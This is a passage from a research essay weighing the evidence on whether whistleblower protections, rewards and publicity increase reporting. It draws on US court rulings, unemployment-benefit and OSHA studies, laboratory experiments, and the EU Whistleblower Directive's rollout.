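Rewards could also encourage people to wait. Because the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, someone who discovers a small fraud might let it grow. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, office workers and managers who knew about Dodd-Frank seemed more inclined to delay. Interviews then showed that people were confused about whether the threshold applied to the size of the fraud or the penalties, so clearer instructions might reduce the problem. The SEC can also cut an award for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025.

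The hardest objection to test is that payment crowds out moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of duty may hold back if colleagues will assume she did it for money. Few employees in the 2010 federal survey called a cash award important, though people may not like to admit that money matters to them. The False Claims Act study can't settle the question because the rulings increased an existing reward, and any crowding out would probably have happened when Congress first offered to pay. Experiments, described in a later section, can compare people who are offered money with people who are not.

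### Taking protection away

Dey and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of the reward, but none of these studies isolates the effect of the protection. To do that, a study would need a change in the ban on retaliation that left rewards and secrecy as they were. The Supreme Court made such a change in February 2018, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*.

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company fired him in 2014. He had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, so he sued under Dodd-Frank, although he had not told the SEC about the violations. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, but it also protects disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley requires or protects, including internal reports. Proskauer's *US Supreme Court Holds That Anti-Retaliation Provisions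 of Dodd-Frank Apply Only* explains that the SEC had therefore made a rule protecting people who had never contacted it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the SEC's reading, and Somers lost.

The ruling affected employees who report only inside the company, the group that most often ends up in retaliation cases. Kohn, Petit and colleagues, in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, reviewed 102 Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank cases from 2010 to 2018. In 91% of them the employee had reported only inside the company, in 5% only to the government, and in 4% to both. Of 19 cases that employees won on the merits, 18 involved only internal reports.

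Kohn and colleagues, who work at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, conclude that internal reporting is more dangerous, but the figures can't show that without knowing how many people used each route. Suppose that 950 employees report only to a manager and 50 report only to the SEC, and that employers retaliate against 10% of each group. Internal reporters would make up 95% of the victims even though both routes were equally risky. It's still plausible that internal reporting is riskier, since a manager usually knows who complained and the SEC keeps names secret. The figures do support their case for changing the law, because most of the people who sue are internal reporters, whom Dodd-Frank doesn't protect. In March 2023 senators from both parties introduced a bill to restore that protection.

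The ruling also gave employees a reason to bypass their managers. As the Court read the Act, someone who tells both the SEC and her boss has Dodd-Frank's protection even if the company punishes her only for telling her boss. A careful lawyer would now advise an employee to contact the SEC first. The limits on protection therefore encourage employees to take reports outside the company, as critics had feared the rewards would.

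Researchers could use an earlier disagreement between courts to measure the protection's effect on internal reporting. According to Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), the appeals court that covers Texas excluded internal reporters from the protection in 2013, while the one that covers New York included them in 2015. The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling therefore took protection away from internal reporters in New York but changed nothing in Texas. The SEC offered the same rewards and secrecy in both states. If the protection encouraged people to report, internal reports should have fallen in New York relative to Texas after 2018.

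Such a study would need companies' records of internal reports by state. It would also need the number of tips employees in each state sent to the SEC, because some New Yorkers may only have changed where they reported. Even then, it would measure only the value of Dodd-Frank's extra remedies. As Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes, people who report internally can still bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim if they file in time. If reporting in New York didn't fall, the reason might be that Sarbanes-Oxley was enough protection, or that few employees had known about either law.

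## Do employees report more when losing a job costs them less?

Employees report more workplace hazards when losing a job costs them less. They sent the regulator more complaints after US states sharply raised unemployment benefits. The evidence on protection laws is less direct because the best study counted injuries rather than reports. It found that workplaces became safer after courts banned retaliatory firing. Publicity can also increase reporting. After a regulator issues a press release about one unsafe workplace, it receives about 15% more tips from nearby workplaces for roughly six months.

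### Unemployment benefits as a test

American workers who lose their jobs can usually claim a weekly benefit from their state for several months. In the earlier model, a higher benefit reduces L, the loss that retaliation would cause. It doesn't reward reporting or change anyone's right to sue.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, used large increases in unemployment benefits to test whether the cost of losing a job deters employees from reporting. States set their own benefits and raise them at different times. An increase in one state makes dismissal less costly only for employees there, so employees in other states can serve as a comparison. They counted the safety complaints that employees at each facility sent to the regulator.

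Complaints rose after the increases, and so did violations and penalties. This suggests that many of the extra complaints were about real hazards.

The effects appeared mainly at firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos expected retaliation to be more likely. The model predicts this pattern because it multiplies L by r, the chance of retaliation. Suppose an increase is worth $5,000 to a worker who loses her job. It lowers her expected cost of complaining by $2,000 if she thinks there is a 40% chance she will be fired for it, but by only $200 if she thinks the chance is 4%. However, badly run firms probably also have more hazards to report, which could explain part of the pattern.

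### North Carolina cuts its benefits

A benefit cut should have the opposite effect, and North Carolina made an unusually deep one in 2013. It lowered the maximum weekly payment from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, so the most a person could collect fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. Residents also lost access to a federal program that could pay benefits for another 47 weeks.

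Dahl and Knepper (2022; final version in the *American Economic Review*, March 2026) examined what happened to sexual harassment charges at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* The commission tells the employer about a charge within ten days, so employees would find it hard to file one anonymously.

Nobody can count the victims who don't file charges, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the strength of the charges that were filed. If victims have more to lose, those with milder or less clear-cut cases should be the first to decide not to file, leaving a larger share of strong charges. After the cut, the share of North Carolina's charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30%, relative to other states. For example, if 23 of every 100 charges had merit before the cut and 23 of the other 77 victims then decided not to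 file, the share with merit would rise to about 30%.

A charge counted as having merit if the employer settled, the employee withdrew it after receiving something, or the commission found reasonable cause. A victim who badly needs money might settle sooner, which would raise the share of charges with merit even if no additional victims stayed silent. But the results were similar when the researchers looked at settlements and the commission's findings separately. The method also assumes that harassment did not become more severe for some unrelated reason.

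### How far the result carries

Changes in benefits can coincide with other changes that affect how often employees report. A legislature that raises benefits to help workers might also spend more on safety inspections, and a recession might lead both to higher benefits and to cuts in maintenance. North Carolina's cut helps separate the effect of benefits from these other causes because the state made it when its unemployment fund was close to insolvency and the job market was recovering. The state also reduced income taxes soon afterwards. Dahl and Knepper argue that this should have made jobs easier to find, so their estimate may be too low.

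More generous unemployment benefits could also make people less careful about keeping their jobs. Earlier research cited by Dahl and Knepper found that supermarket cashiers became less productive when benefits rose. Some of the extra safety complaints may have come from employees who had become more willing to quarrel with a manager, though this hardly matters to the regulator if the hazards are real.

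An accountant who discovers fraud might not respond in the same way. A worker who complains about an unguarded machine may be protecting her own hands, and an inspector can see the machine, whereas proving fraud usually takes documents and months of work. A maximum benefit of $535 a week also replaces much less of an accountant's salary than of a warehouse worker's. Nor does it reduce the risk that no other firm will hire the accountant.

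Dismissal is also only one form of retaliation, and unemployment benefits don't help whistleblowers who keep their jobs but are shunned by their coworkers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that employers unjustly fired 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers it examined, while 27% to 37% suffered harassment and 13% to 23% received death threats. Thirty case studies can't show what happens to a typical whistleblower, but the federal surveys also found that shunning was more common than dismissal.

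Even so, the benefit studies show that fear of losing income suppresses reports, and that money paid without a lawsuit can reduce that fear. In the earlier example, a witness who stood to lose $300,000 faced an expected cost of $108,000 for reporting. If retaliation meant dismissal and she could then collect $14,000 in benefits, the expected cost would fall by about 4.7%, compared with only 1.8% from a right to sue with a 19.6% chance of success. She would also receive the benefits while she was out of work and needed money for rent.

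This strengthens the case for interim relief. A statute could also guarantee unemployment benefits to anyone who loses a job soon after a protected disclosure. Otherwise, an employer may be able to block the benefits by alleging misconduct, the same excuse it might use in court.

### When courts banned retaliatory firing

The default rule in the United States is at-will employment, under which an employer can fire someone for almost any reason. State courts created a "public policy exception" to this rule. The exception began in 1959, when a California court protected an employee who had refused to commit perjury. Courts extended it in 1973 to employees who claimed compensation for workplace injuries and in 1981 to whistleblowers. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

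*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared injury rates in states that adopted the exception with rates in states that had not yet adopted it. Adoption reduced injuries by 11% to 13%. The drop was clear by the following year and lasted at least five years. It appeared both in records of inspections after serious accidents and in a separate count of workplace deaths. Injuries were not falling faster in the adopting states before adoption, and the exception had no detectable effect on fatal injuries outside work.

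This is the most convincing attempt to separate the effect of a protection law from the effect of the scandal that might have prompted it. A court can create the exception only when a suitable dispute comes before it, so the timing depends partly on chance. Earlier research cited by Johnson and colleagues found that neither politics nor the economy predicted when a state would adopt the exception.

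State statutes had weaker effects than the court-made exception. In the simplest comparison, whistleblower statutes reduced serious accidents by about 8%, but that estimate varied with the statistical model, and the effect on workplace deaths was never significant. Statutes that protected people who claimed injury compensation had no detectable effect. Johnson and colleagues think the statutes had weaker effects because most allowed only compensation, while an employee suing under the court-made exception could also win punitive damages, which have no upper limit. The few statutes that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more than the others.

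That fits the earlier point that a law may influence employers more than witnesses. The federal workplace safety law bans retaliation but imposes no fine for it, so employers have little to fear. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

However, we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing. The exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation, and those claims raise an employer's insurance costs, which may have given employers another reason to prevent injuries. We also can't tell whether reporting rose, because injuries may have fallen either because workers complained more or because employers fixed hazards when they expected complaints.

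It is also hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of workers knowing about it. Injuries fell more at unionized workplaces, even though union contracts often already restricted unfair dismissal. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the exception had more effect there because unions told workers about their rights and helped them file claims.

Bozos and colleagues, in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, studied state laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics. They compared workplaces belonging to the same company in different states. Injuries fell where states had adopted these laws, especially strong ones, and differences between companies can't explain the drop. The drop was larger in industries where workers change jobs easily, which fits the idea that people speak up more readily when they can find other work. But these laws protect people from lawsuits, not from dismissal,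 and legislatures chose when to pass them, so the timing wasn't random.

*The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws* also compares states, but it tests New York's extension of rewards to people who report corporate tax violations.

### Measuring awareness by counting web pages

In *Whistleblower laws and exposed corruption in the United States*, Goel and Nelson (2014) tried to measure how well known each state's protections were by using internet searches to count pages about whistleblower laws, adjusted for population. They compared the results with corruption convictions and found that more corruption came to light in states with greater awareness. Awareness also seemed to matter more than the number or quality of a state's protections.

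A corruption scandal produces both convictions and web pages about whistleblowing. Goel and Nelson ran additional searches about six months later, which makes it less likely that a single incident distorted the counts. But a state with a long history of corruption could have many convictions and many such pages for years, even if the law had no effect. The pages were also counted after the convictions they were supposed to explain. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of scandals. The number of web pages also may not reflect what employees know.

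Cordis and Lambert (2017), in *Whistleblower laws and corporate fraud*, found the opposite pattern for private companies. In the 18 states that they counted as protecting private employees, greater awareness of the law went with fewer corporate fraud convictions, which they interpret as deterrence. Both this interpretation and that of the other study, where more convictions suggested success, could be right if awareness exposes corrupt officials but deters dishonest companies. But convictions are then as ambiguous a measure as the number of reports, because either a rise or a fall could mean that the law is working.

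Researchers also differ on which laws to include. Johnson and colleagues count 35 states with whistleblower statutes, about twice as many as Cordis and Lambert, probably because the two studies define protection differently.

### What a press release can do

OSHA's press releases allow a cleaner test of publicity. The agency usually issued one when the penalty for safety violations exceeded an undisclosed threshold, most often $40,000. A company fined $41,000 would usually get a press release and one fined $39,000 would not, although their violations might be similar.

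*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied 554 releases issued between 2003 and 2023 about OSHA penalties no more than $30,000 above the threshold for a press release. It counted tips to OSHA from the penalized employer's industry and county in the six months before and after each release. For comparison, it used counties in the same state where OSHA had inspected the same industry at about the same time but imposed a penalty below the threshold. Nobody gained new legal rights or a reward, so the publicity is the most likely cause of any difference.

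| Type of press release | Change in tips |
|---|---|
| All releases | +15% |
| An employee's tip had led to the inspection | +37% |
| Something else had led to the inspection | +9% |
| Told readers how to contact OSHA's whistleblower program | +19% |
| Did not mention the program | No significant change |
| Received news coverage | +20% |
| Received no news coverage | No significant change |
| State with higher union membership | +20% |
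| State with lower union membership | No significant change |

A 15% increase is less than one extra tip per release, or about 400 tips in total. The extra tips seem to have been as useful as others. Inspections prompted by tips rose by 14%, and the violations and fines resulting from those inspections rose by 21%.

The second and third rows of the table are the best evidence that employees care whether a regulator will act. In an earlier survey of almost 4,000 employees by Leonelli, about half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies. A press release about an inspection that began with a tip gives employees a local example of a regulator acting on a report. In the model, it raises q, the chance that a report leads to action. But which inspections began with tips was not random. Those inspections may have involved hazards that workers elsewhere could easily recognize,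 and tips about the same kinds of hazard as the release rose by 35%.

Heese and Leonelli also found that reported injuries fell by 48% between seven months and two years after a release. The extra tips probably don't explain the whole drop, because Matthew Johnson, who led the study of retaliatory firing, had earlier found that companies improved safety after OSHA's press releases. If employers were removing hazards, workers had less to report, so the 15% rise in tips may understate how much more willing they became to speak.

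The effect on tips disappeared after about six months. Airport screeners' confidence similarly rose after they gained legal protection in 2012, then faded. A regulator that wants more tips would probably have to keep publicizing its cases.

The union results suggest that publicity may not be enough to increase reporting when employees fear for their jobs. Heese and Leonelli used low union membership as a sign that retaliation was a greater concern, and they found no significant rise in tips in states where membership was low. The difference between these states and those with higher membership is only marginally significant, and the two groups differ in many other ways. Still, a worker who is confident that OSHA will inspect her factory may not call if she expects her employer to find out. In Leonelli's survey, 59% of employees believed their identity would come out even if they reported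 anonymously.

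## What do experiments show about telling people they are protected?

In laboratory experiments, people report more misconduct when nobody can punish them for it, but they also make more false reports. In the most detailed experiment, investigators responded by looking into fewer reports, so misconduct did not fall. Written assurances have less predictable effects. People told about Sarbanes-Oxley's protections said they would report more, but student auditors who read a detailed promise of protection thought reporting was less likely. Nobody in these experiments risked a career, so the experiments are better evidence of how protection works than of how large its effects would be.

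### A workplace game

Unlike regulators, experimenters know exactly how much misconduct took place. In *Whistleblower protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) used a game to test whether protecting employees increases reporting and reduces wrongdoing. Their 2018 draft describes the game in full. The players were 600 students at the University of Hamburg, who each played thirty rounds in groups of four that changed every round and earned 21 euros on average.

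The employer first decides whether to break a rule that protects a bystander. If the employer breaks it, the employer gains 50 points and the bystander loses 70. The employee decides whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate if the employer broke the rule, and whether to ask if the employer did not. The prosecutor sees whether the employee made a report but not whether it is true. An investigation always reveals whether the employer broke the rule, and a guilty employer is fined 60 points. Finally, the employer can fire the employee, who earns 40 points by staying and nothing if fired.

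Half the employees are productive, with an output of 80 points, and the other half produce 30. A replacement produces 70, so an employer who fires a productive employee for reporting loses 10 points of output. Unproductive employees can expect to be fired anyway, so if reporting protects them, they have a reason to report even an innocent employer.

Groups played under different rules. In some, the employer could fire anyone. In others, any report protected the employee's job, which Mechtenberg and colleagues' 2017 draft calls "belief-based" protection. This rule represents laws like those in the United States, which protect employees who reasonably believe what they report. Under "fact-based" protection, employees were protected only if the prosecutor investigated and confirmed the misconduct.

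| | No protection | Belief-based | Fact-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
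| Employers of productive employees who broke the rule | 42% | 56% | 46% |
| Employers of unproductive employees who broke the rule | 38% | 39% | 20% |

Without protection, employers fired 30% of the productive employees who reported and only 1% of those who did not, so employees had good reason to fear retaliation. Belief-based protection raised truthful reporting by more than 20 percentage points, as the theory behind anti-retaliation statutes predicts.

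But belief-based protection did not reduce misconduct. Among employers of productive employees, misconduct rose from 42% to 56%. The rise is not statistically significant, but the researchers had predicted a fall. Under fact-based protection, employers of unproductive employees broke the rule about half as often as under belief-based protection, although the difference from no protection was not significant.

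### Why more reports did not deter misconduct

The prosecutor's payoffs explain much of this. Investigating costs the prosecutor 20 points if the employer is innocent and 10 if the employer is guilty. Ignoring a guilty employer costs 20. If m is the chance that a report is true, investigating is cheaper when

10m + 20(1 − m) < 20m

which means that m must be above two thirds. Without protection, 71% of reports were true. Under belief-based protection only 58% were, so a prosecutor who cared only about points would have ignored them all.

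Many prosecutors kept investigating, apparently because they cared about the bystander. Those who split money equally with a stranger in a separate task were 27 percentage points more likely to act on a report than those who kept everything. But between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 73% to 57%, while the share of unproductive employees willing to make a false report rose from 77% to 90%.

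An employer's chance of being caught depends on both the employee and the prosecutor. Averaged over the two kinds of employee, and including the investigations that prosecutors opened without a report, that chance is about 71% with no protection, 62% with belief-based protection and 70% with fact-based protection. Breaking the rule is worth 50 − 60p points to the employer, where p is the chance of being caught. Its value therefore rose from about 7.5 points with no protection to 13 under belief-based protection, even though witnesses reported more misconduct. This calculation leaves out any effect on whom the employer could fire.

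The game probably exaggerates the problem of false reports, because players can lie without penalty and a false report looks exactly like a true one. Outside the game, reports contain names, dates and perhaps documents, so an investigator can often tell quickly when one is baseless. Laws that require a reasonable belief also don't protect someone who knowingly lies. When higher unemployment benefits made American workers more willing to complain about safety, regulators found more violations. Still, if reports increase, an agency with a fixed number of investigators may follow up a smaller share of them, even if all are true.

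Some of the false reports are hard to explain by self-interest. Under belief-based protection, 44 students played a productive employee with an innocent employer. Ten of them always made a false report, although productive employees who kept quiet were almost never at risk. These ten were more averse to risk than the 16 who never made a false report. In another version of the game, the employer lost 10 points whenever there was an investigation. Employees were just as willing to make false reports, even though doing so now harmed an innocent employer.

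The 2017 draft leans toward recommending that lawmakers protect only people whose reports turn out to be true, but the 2018 draft says that this fact-based protection is not meant as a policy recommendation. Investigations in the original game are immediate and never wrong. When the researchers changed the game so that investigations missed 30% of misconduct, rule-breaking rose from 20% to 32% among employers of unproductive employees and from 46% to 65% among employers of productive ones.

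Real investigations can also take years. In Germany, several courts refused to overturn the dismissal of Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse who had correctly reported her employer, before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. Under a fact-based law, an employee bears the whole risk that investigators will be slow or careless.

### Immunity and anonymity

Misconduct did fall in another Hamburg experiment, in which every report led to an investigation. Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, had 147 students play managers, employees and third parties. A manager could embezzle money, gaining 50 points while a third party lost 90. If the employee reported it, the manager lost 10 points to the investigation and another 60 to the fine, and the third party got 80 points back.

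The manager could then cooperate with the employee by sending up to 60 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the employee decided how many to send back. The manager could instead take up to 30 of the employee's points. Immunity meant the manager couldn't take points from an employee who had reported. Anonymity meant the manager learned about the report only after deciding whether to send or take points.

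| | Neither | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who reported embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees who reported an innocent manager | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Rounds with a report | 40% | 46% | 39% | 58% |
| Managers who sent points to the employee | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

Immunity increased truthful reports and reduced embezzlement. Anonymity by itself had no statistically significant effect on either. However, everyone played eight rounds without immunity and then eight rounds with it, so learning may explain some of immunity's apparent effect. Managers embezzled less in the round after an employee reported them, so they might have become more careful even if the rules had stayed the same.

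Employees reported most often, and managers embezzled least often, when employees had both kinds of protection. In that condition, employees filed a report in 58% of rounds although managers embezzled in only 8%, so about six in seven reports were false.

Deterrence persisted despite all these false reports because the investigations were automatic. A prosecutor who needed two thirds of reports to be true, as in the earlier game, would have ignored the reports. Together, the two experiments suggest that protection can deter misconduct if someone keeps investigating, but that it can also make investigators less willing to investigate.

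Anonymity may weaken their response for other reasons. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment by the accounting professors Jacob Rose and James Hunton, with 83 participants, on how audit committee members handle allegations. According to the business magazine strategy+business, participants set aside an average of about $24,000 to investigate anonymous reports and $40,000 to investigate others. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate because they may lack detail and nobody can question the source. But committee members may also hold back to protect themselves, since they could lose their positions if a vigorous investigation forces the company to correct its accounts. In the model from the first section, anonymity lowers r, the chance of retaliation, but it may also lower q, the chance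 that a report leads to action.

### Does protection damage trust?

Wallmeier and Promann found that managers cooperated less with employees who had immunity as well as anonymity. Only 17% of managers sent points to these employees, compared with 34% when employees had anonymity alone. Managers seem to have treated silence about embezzlement as a sign of loyalty. Once employees reported every case, managers could no longer judge loyalty this way and became less willing to trust anyone.

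This matters less if the sign was worthless, and it seems to have been, because employees who kept quiet about embezzlement were no more likely than others to return more than the manager had sent. The comparison also depends on just 19 managers. And an organization may be better off without trust that comes from covering up a theft.

The loss of cooperation could still be large enough to matter. Embezzlement and investigations cost each group about 14 points per round with no protection and about 7.5 with both protections, a saving of about 6.5 points. If a manager who cooperates sends 25 points, tripling them creates 50 new points for the pair. A fall in cooperation from 30% to 17% would then cost about 6.5 points, which would cancel the saving. But this result depends on the experimenters' decision to triple the money. In a workplace where people can cooperate without much personal trust,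 the saving would be larger than the loss.

### When reassurance frightens people

In both games the protection was real, and the participants knew exactly how it worked. Employees usually learn about their protection only from a notice or a training course, and scenario studies have found mixed results on whether these encourage reporting. In such studies, researchers describe an imaginary case of wrongdoing and ask people what they or someone else would do. In a study by Bame-Aldred and colleagues, people told about the protections in Sarbanes-Oxley said they would be more likely to report.

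James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault found evidence that emphasizing protections against retaliation discourages whistleblowing, according to the American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests*. Their participants were 68 graduate auditing students with about a year's work experience on average. They read about an auditor who discovered that the partner in charge of the project was breaking professional rules. The auditor's firm had a hotline for reporting misconduct.

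Half the students read only that the hotline was for reporting improper conduct and that responses were anonymous. The other half also read that nobody who made a report would suffer retaliation, now or in the future. This promise covered "threatening behavior, harassment, loss of job or promotion" and any other professional, personal or financial retaliation. They read that anyone who believed they were suffering retaliation should tell their direct supervisor or the human resources department.

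On a scale from 1 to 9, students who read the short notice rated the likelihood of a report at 5.97 on average, while those who read the long one rated it at 5.09. The long notice also raised the perceived risk to the auditor's promotion from 4.97 to 6.18. (The Association's press release swaps these two scores in one sentence but states the direction of the effect correctly elsewhere.) In *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016), Wainberg explains the result by saying, "All the protections are really a list of the things that can go wrong."

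The 0.88-point difference is an imprecise estimate because each group had only 34 students. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 1.5 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. Besides listing dangers, the long notice told a junior auditor who had accused a powerful partner to take any further trouble to a supervisor, which was unlikely to reassure students. It may also have made them doubt the promise of anonymity, because someone whom nobody can identify shouldn't need protection from retaliation.

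The results don't necessarily contradict each other. A statute offers a remedy from outside the company, while the hotline notice was a promise from the employer, which people who distrust the employer have little reason to believe. In one experiment, 283 adults imagined working for a company that seemed to be committing fraud. Promising protection made people more willing to report, but mainly those who trusted the company.

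In the model, a notice can raise both S, the share of her loss that a witness expects to recover, and r, how likely she thinks retaliation is. Suppose it makes retaliation seem 25% more likely. Her expected loss from reporting then stays the same only if the notice also persuades her that she would recover a fifth of that loss, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The students answered on a nine-point scale rather than giving probabilities, so their answers can't show how close the hotline notice came to that point. But many retaliation claims are worth less than a fifth of the loss after lawyers' fees, so an honest notice could easily discourage people from reporting.

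Wainberg and Perreault recommend that companies still state the ban on retaliation, but briefly, and that they also describe their commitment to ethical behavior and publicize cases in which employees reported successfully. The last recommendation fits the finding that tips rose after OSHA's press releases, especially when an employee's tip had led to the inspection.

### Rewards, duties and fines

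Governments can also tell people that they will be paid for reporting, that they have a duty to report, or that they will be fined if they don't. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared these approaches with protection in *The incentives matrix* (2010), a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees chosen to be representative. They found that offering money led to less reporting in some cases, which is the crowding out of moral motives that critics of rewards worry about.

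Feldman and Lobel also found what they call a "holier-than-thou effect", a tendency for people to think themselves more principled than others. This is a problem for any survey about whistleblowing. Someone who likes to think money doesn't influence her may say a reward would put her off, but behave differently when offered real money.

Experiments with real money are more favorable to rewards. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that paying laboratory participants to report significantly increased reporting, without substantially crowding out motives connected with other people's approval. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, also a laboratory experiment, found that rewards, fines for failing to report, and even a simple command to report all increased reporting. If the effect of a command holds outside the laboratory, a clear legal duty to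 report might persuade some witnesses at little cost to the government, but it would also expose them to retaliation unless the law protected them.

Rewards may work less well in real workplaces. Wallmeier and Promann cite a field experiment by Stefano Fiorin, in which education employees became less willing to report colleagues' absences when they were paid for it and the colleague would face consequences. Reporting a coworker may feel more like a betrayal than reporting a stranger in a computer game. Reporting an absence also differs from exposing a company's fraud, so the finding doesn't show that SEC rewards discourage people from reporting.

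### From 27 cents to a career

An employee fired in Mechtenberg and colleagues' game lost 40 points, worth 2.67 euros. Only three of the thirty rounds counted towards a student's pay, so the expected loss was about 27 cents, while the witness in the earlier example stood to lose $300,000. The students playing the game also had no colleagues who might shun them and no future employers to worry about.

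Between 64% and 76% of unprotected participants reported, compared with 30% to 50% of federal employees in the surveys, probably because the stakes in the game were low. Participants had less fear for protection to remove, so the game could understate what a fully effective law would achieve. But it could also overstate the effect of existing laws, because employers in the game can't fire a protected employee, while under most real laws an employer can still fire her and she must then sue. We therefore can't use the size of the effect in the game to predict the effect of any actual statute.

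The direction of the effects is more reliable. Wallmeier and Promann cite research showing that people who behave unethically in the laboratory also tend to do so outside it. More importantly, workers with real jobs complained more when they had less to lose from dismissal, as one would expect from the games. Real investigators could also plausibly react as the prosecutors in the games did, because they have limited time and learn from experience which kinds of report are worth following up.

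Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual reports, since people risk nothing by saying they would report a fraud. Comparing two randomly chosen groups helps, because both are likely to exaggerate. But a paragraph about legal protection may hint at the answer the researchers want, and only the group that reads it gets the hint. US federal agencies have trained employees about their rights on a large scale, and this seems to have increased employees' confidence in the law more than it increased reporting.

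A detailed notice may also frighten a real witness less than it frightens a student. A student reading about an imaginary auditor might not think of harassment until the notice mentions it, but someone who has just found evidence against her own boss has probably thought about it a lot already. She may also have weeks to consult her family or a lawyer.

A large employer could test this directly by randomly assigning different hotline notices to its offices. Some offices might get a one-sentence ban on retaliation, others a detailed list of protections, and others an account of an employee who reported fraud and was later promoted. The employer would then compare how many reports investigators confirmed in each group of offices. Serious misconduct is rare, so the test would need many offices and probably several years, but it would study people whose real jobs could be at risk if they reported.

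## Have whistleblower laws in the European Union raised reporting?

We can't tell from the available figures whether the EU's whistleblower laws have raised reporting. Authorities in France, Latvia, Romania and Denmark have recently received more reports, but each increase was between two years when the new law was already in force. Publicity, new rules about what to count, or a greater need for help could explain the increases. According to three assessments from spring 2026, the new laws cover many people but often fail those who need compensation or their job back. None of them measured how many people who witness wrongdoing report it.

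### What the Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is based on the same theory as the American statutes, that fear of retaliation keeps witnesses from reporting. A directive sets goals that member states' laws must achieve, so each country had to pass its own law to carry it out, a process called transposition.

The technical annex to *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, describes the directive's main rules. Private employers with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Every country must also name authorities to receive external reports, and whistleblowers can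 go to them without reporting internally first. People who go public are protected only if earlier reports led to no action or the danger is imminent.

The rules cover current and former employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees and shareholders. Anyone who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The Directive bans retaliation and reverses the burden of proof. Countries must provide interim relief, full compensation and penalties severe enough to deter employers. The Directive offers no reward, and French law excludes anyone who receives direct payment for reporting.

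In the earlier model, the ban and the remedies should lower r (the chance of retaliation) and raise S (the expected compensation), and the duty to follow up should raise q (the chance of action). The protection and the new channels arrived together, as with Sarbanes-Oxley, so a rise in reporting wouldn't show which had caused it.

The Directive applies only to breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as public procurement, financial services, product safety, the environment and data protection, and it does not affect national rules on classified information. A witness may struggle to tell whether a breach falls in a listed area. Denmark therefore extended its law to any serious offense, and 26 of the 40 organizations that answered an EESC questionnaire said their country's law also went beyond the listed areas.

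### Most countries were late

EU countries had until December 17, 2021 to put the whistleblower directive into national law. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had notified the European Commission of complete laws by then, and the Commission began proceedings against the other 24 countries. Most passed their laws in 2023, and Estonia and Poland finished in 2024. The EU's Court of Justice fined six countries, including Germany and Poland, for the delay. Countries could give companies with 50 to 249 workers until December 2023 to set up internal reporting channels.

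All 27 EU countries now have a whistleblower law. Fewer than half had one before the Directive, according to *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026). Employees in much of the EU have therefore had these rights for only about three years, which is too short a time for many retaliation cases to have reached a final judgment.

### What the national counts show

Four countries have some figures on recent trends:

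| | Earlier law | Law carrying out the Directive | Reports since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2016 | 2022 | Complaints to the Defender of Rights rose from 519 in 2024 to more than 900 in 2025 |
| Latvia | 2019 | 2022 | 409 reports in 2024, up 4% on 2023 |
| Romania | 2004, public sector only | 2022 | External reports nearly doubled in 2024 |
| Denmark | No general law | 2021 | A "significant rise" in 2024 at the national external channel |

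The French figures come from Modern Ghana's *Whistleblowing is on the rise in France, but expert says support remains lacking*, and the others come from the EESC's annex, which relies partly on information from organizations in each country.

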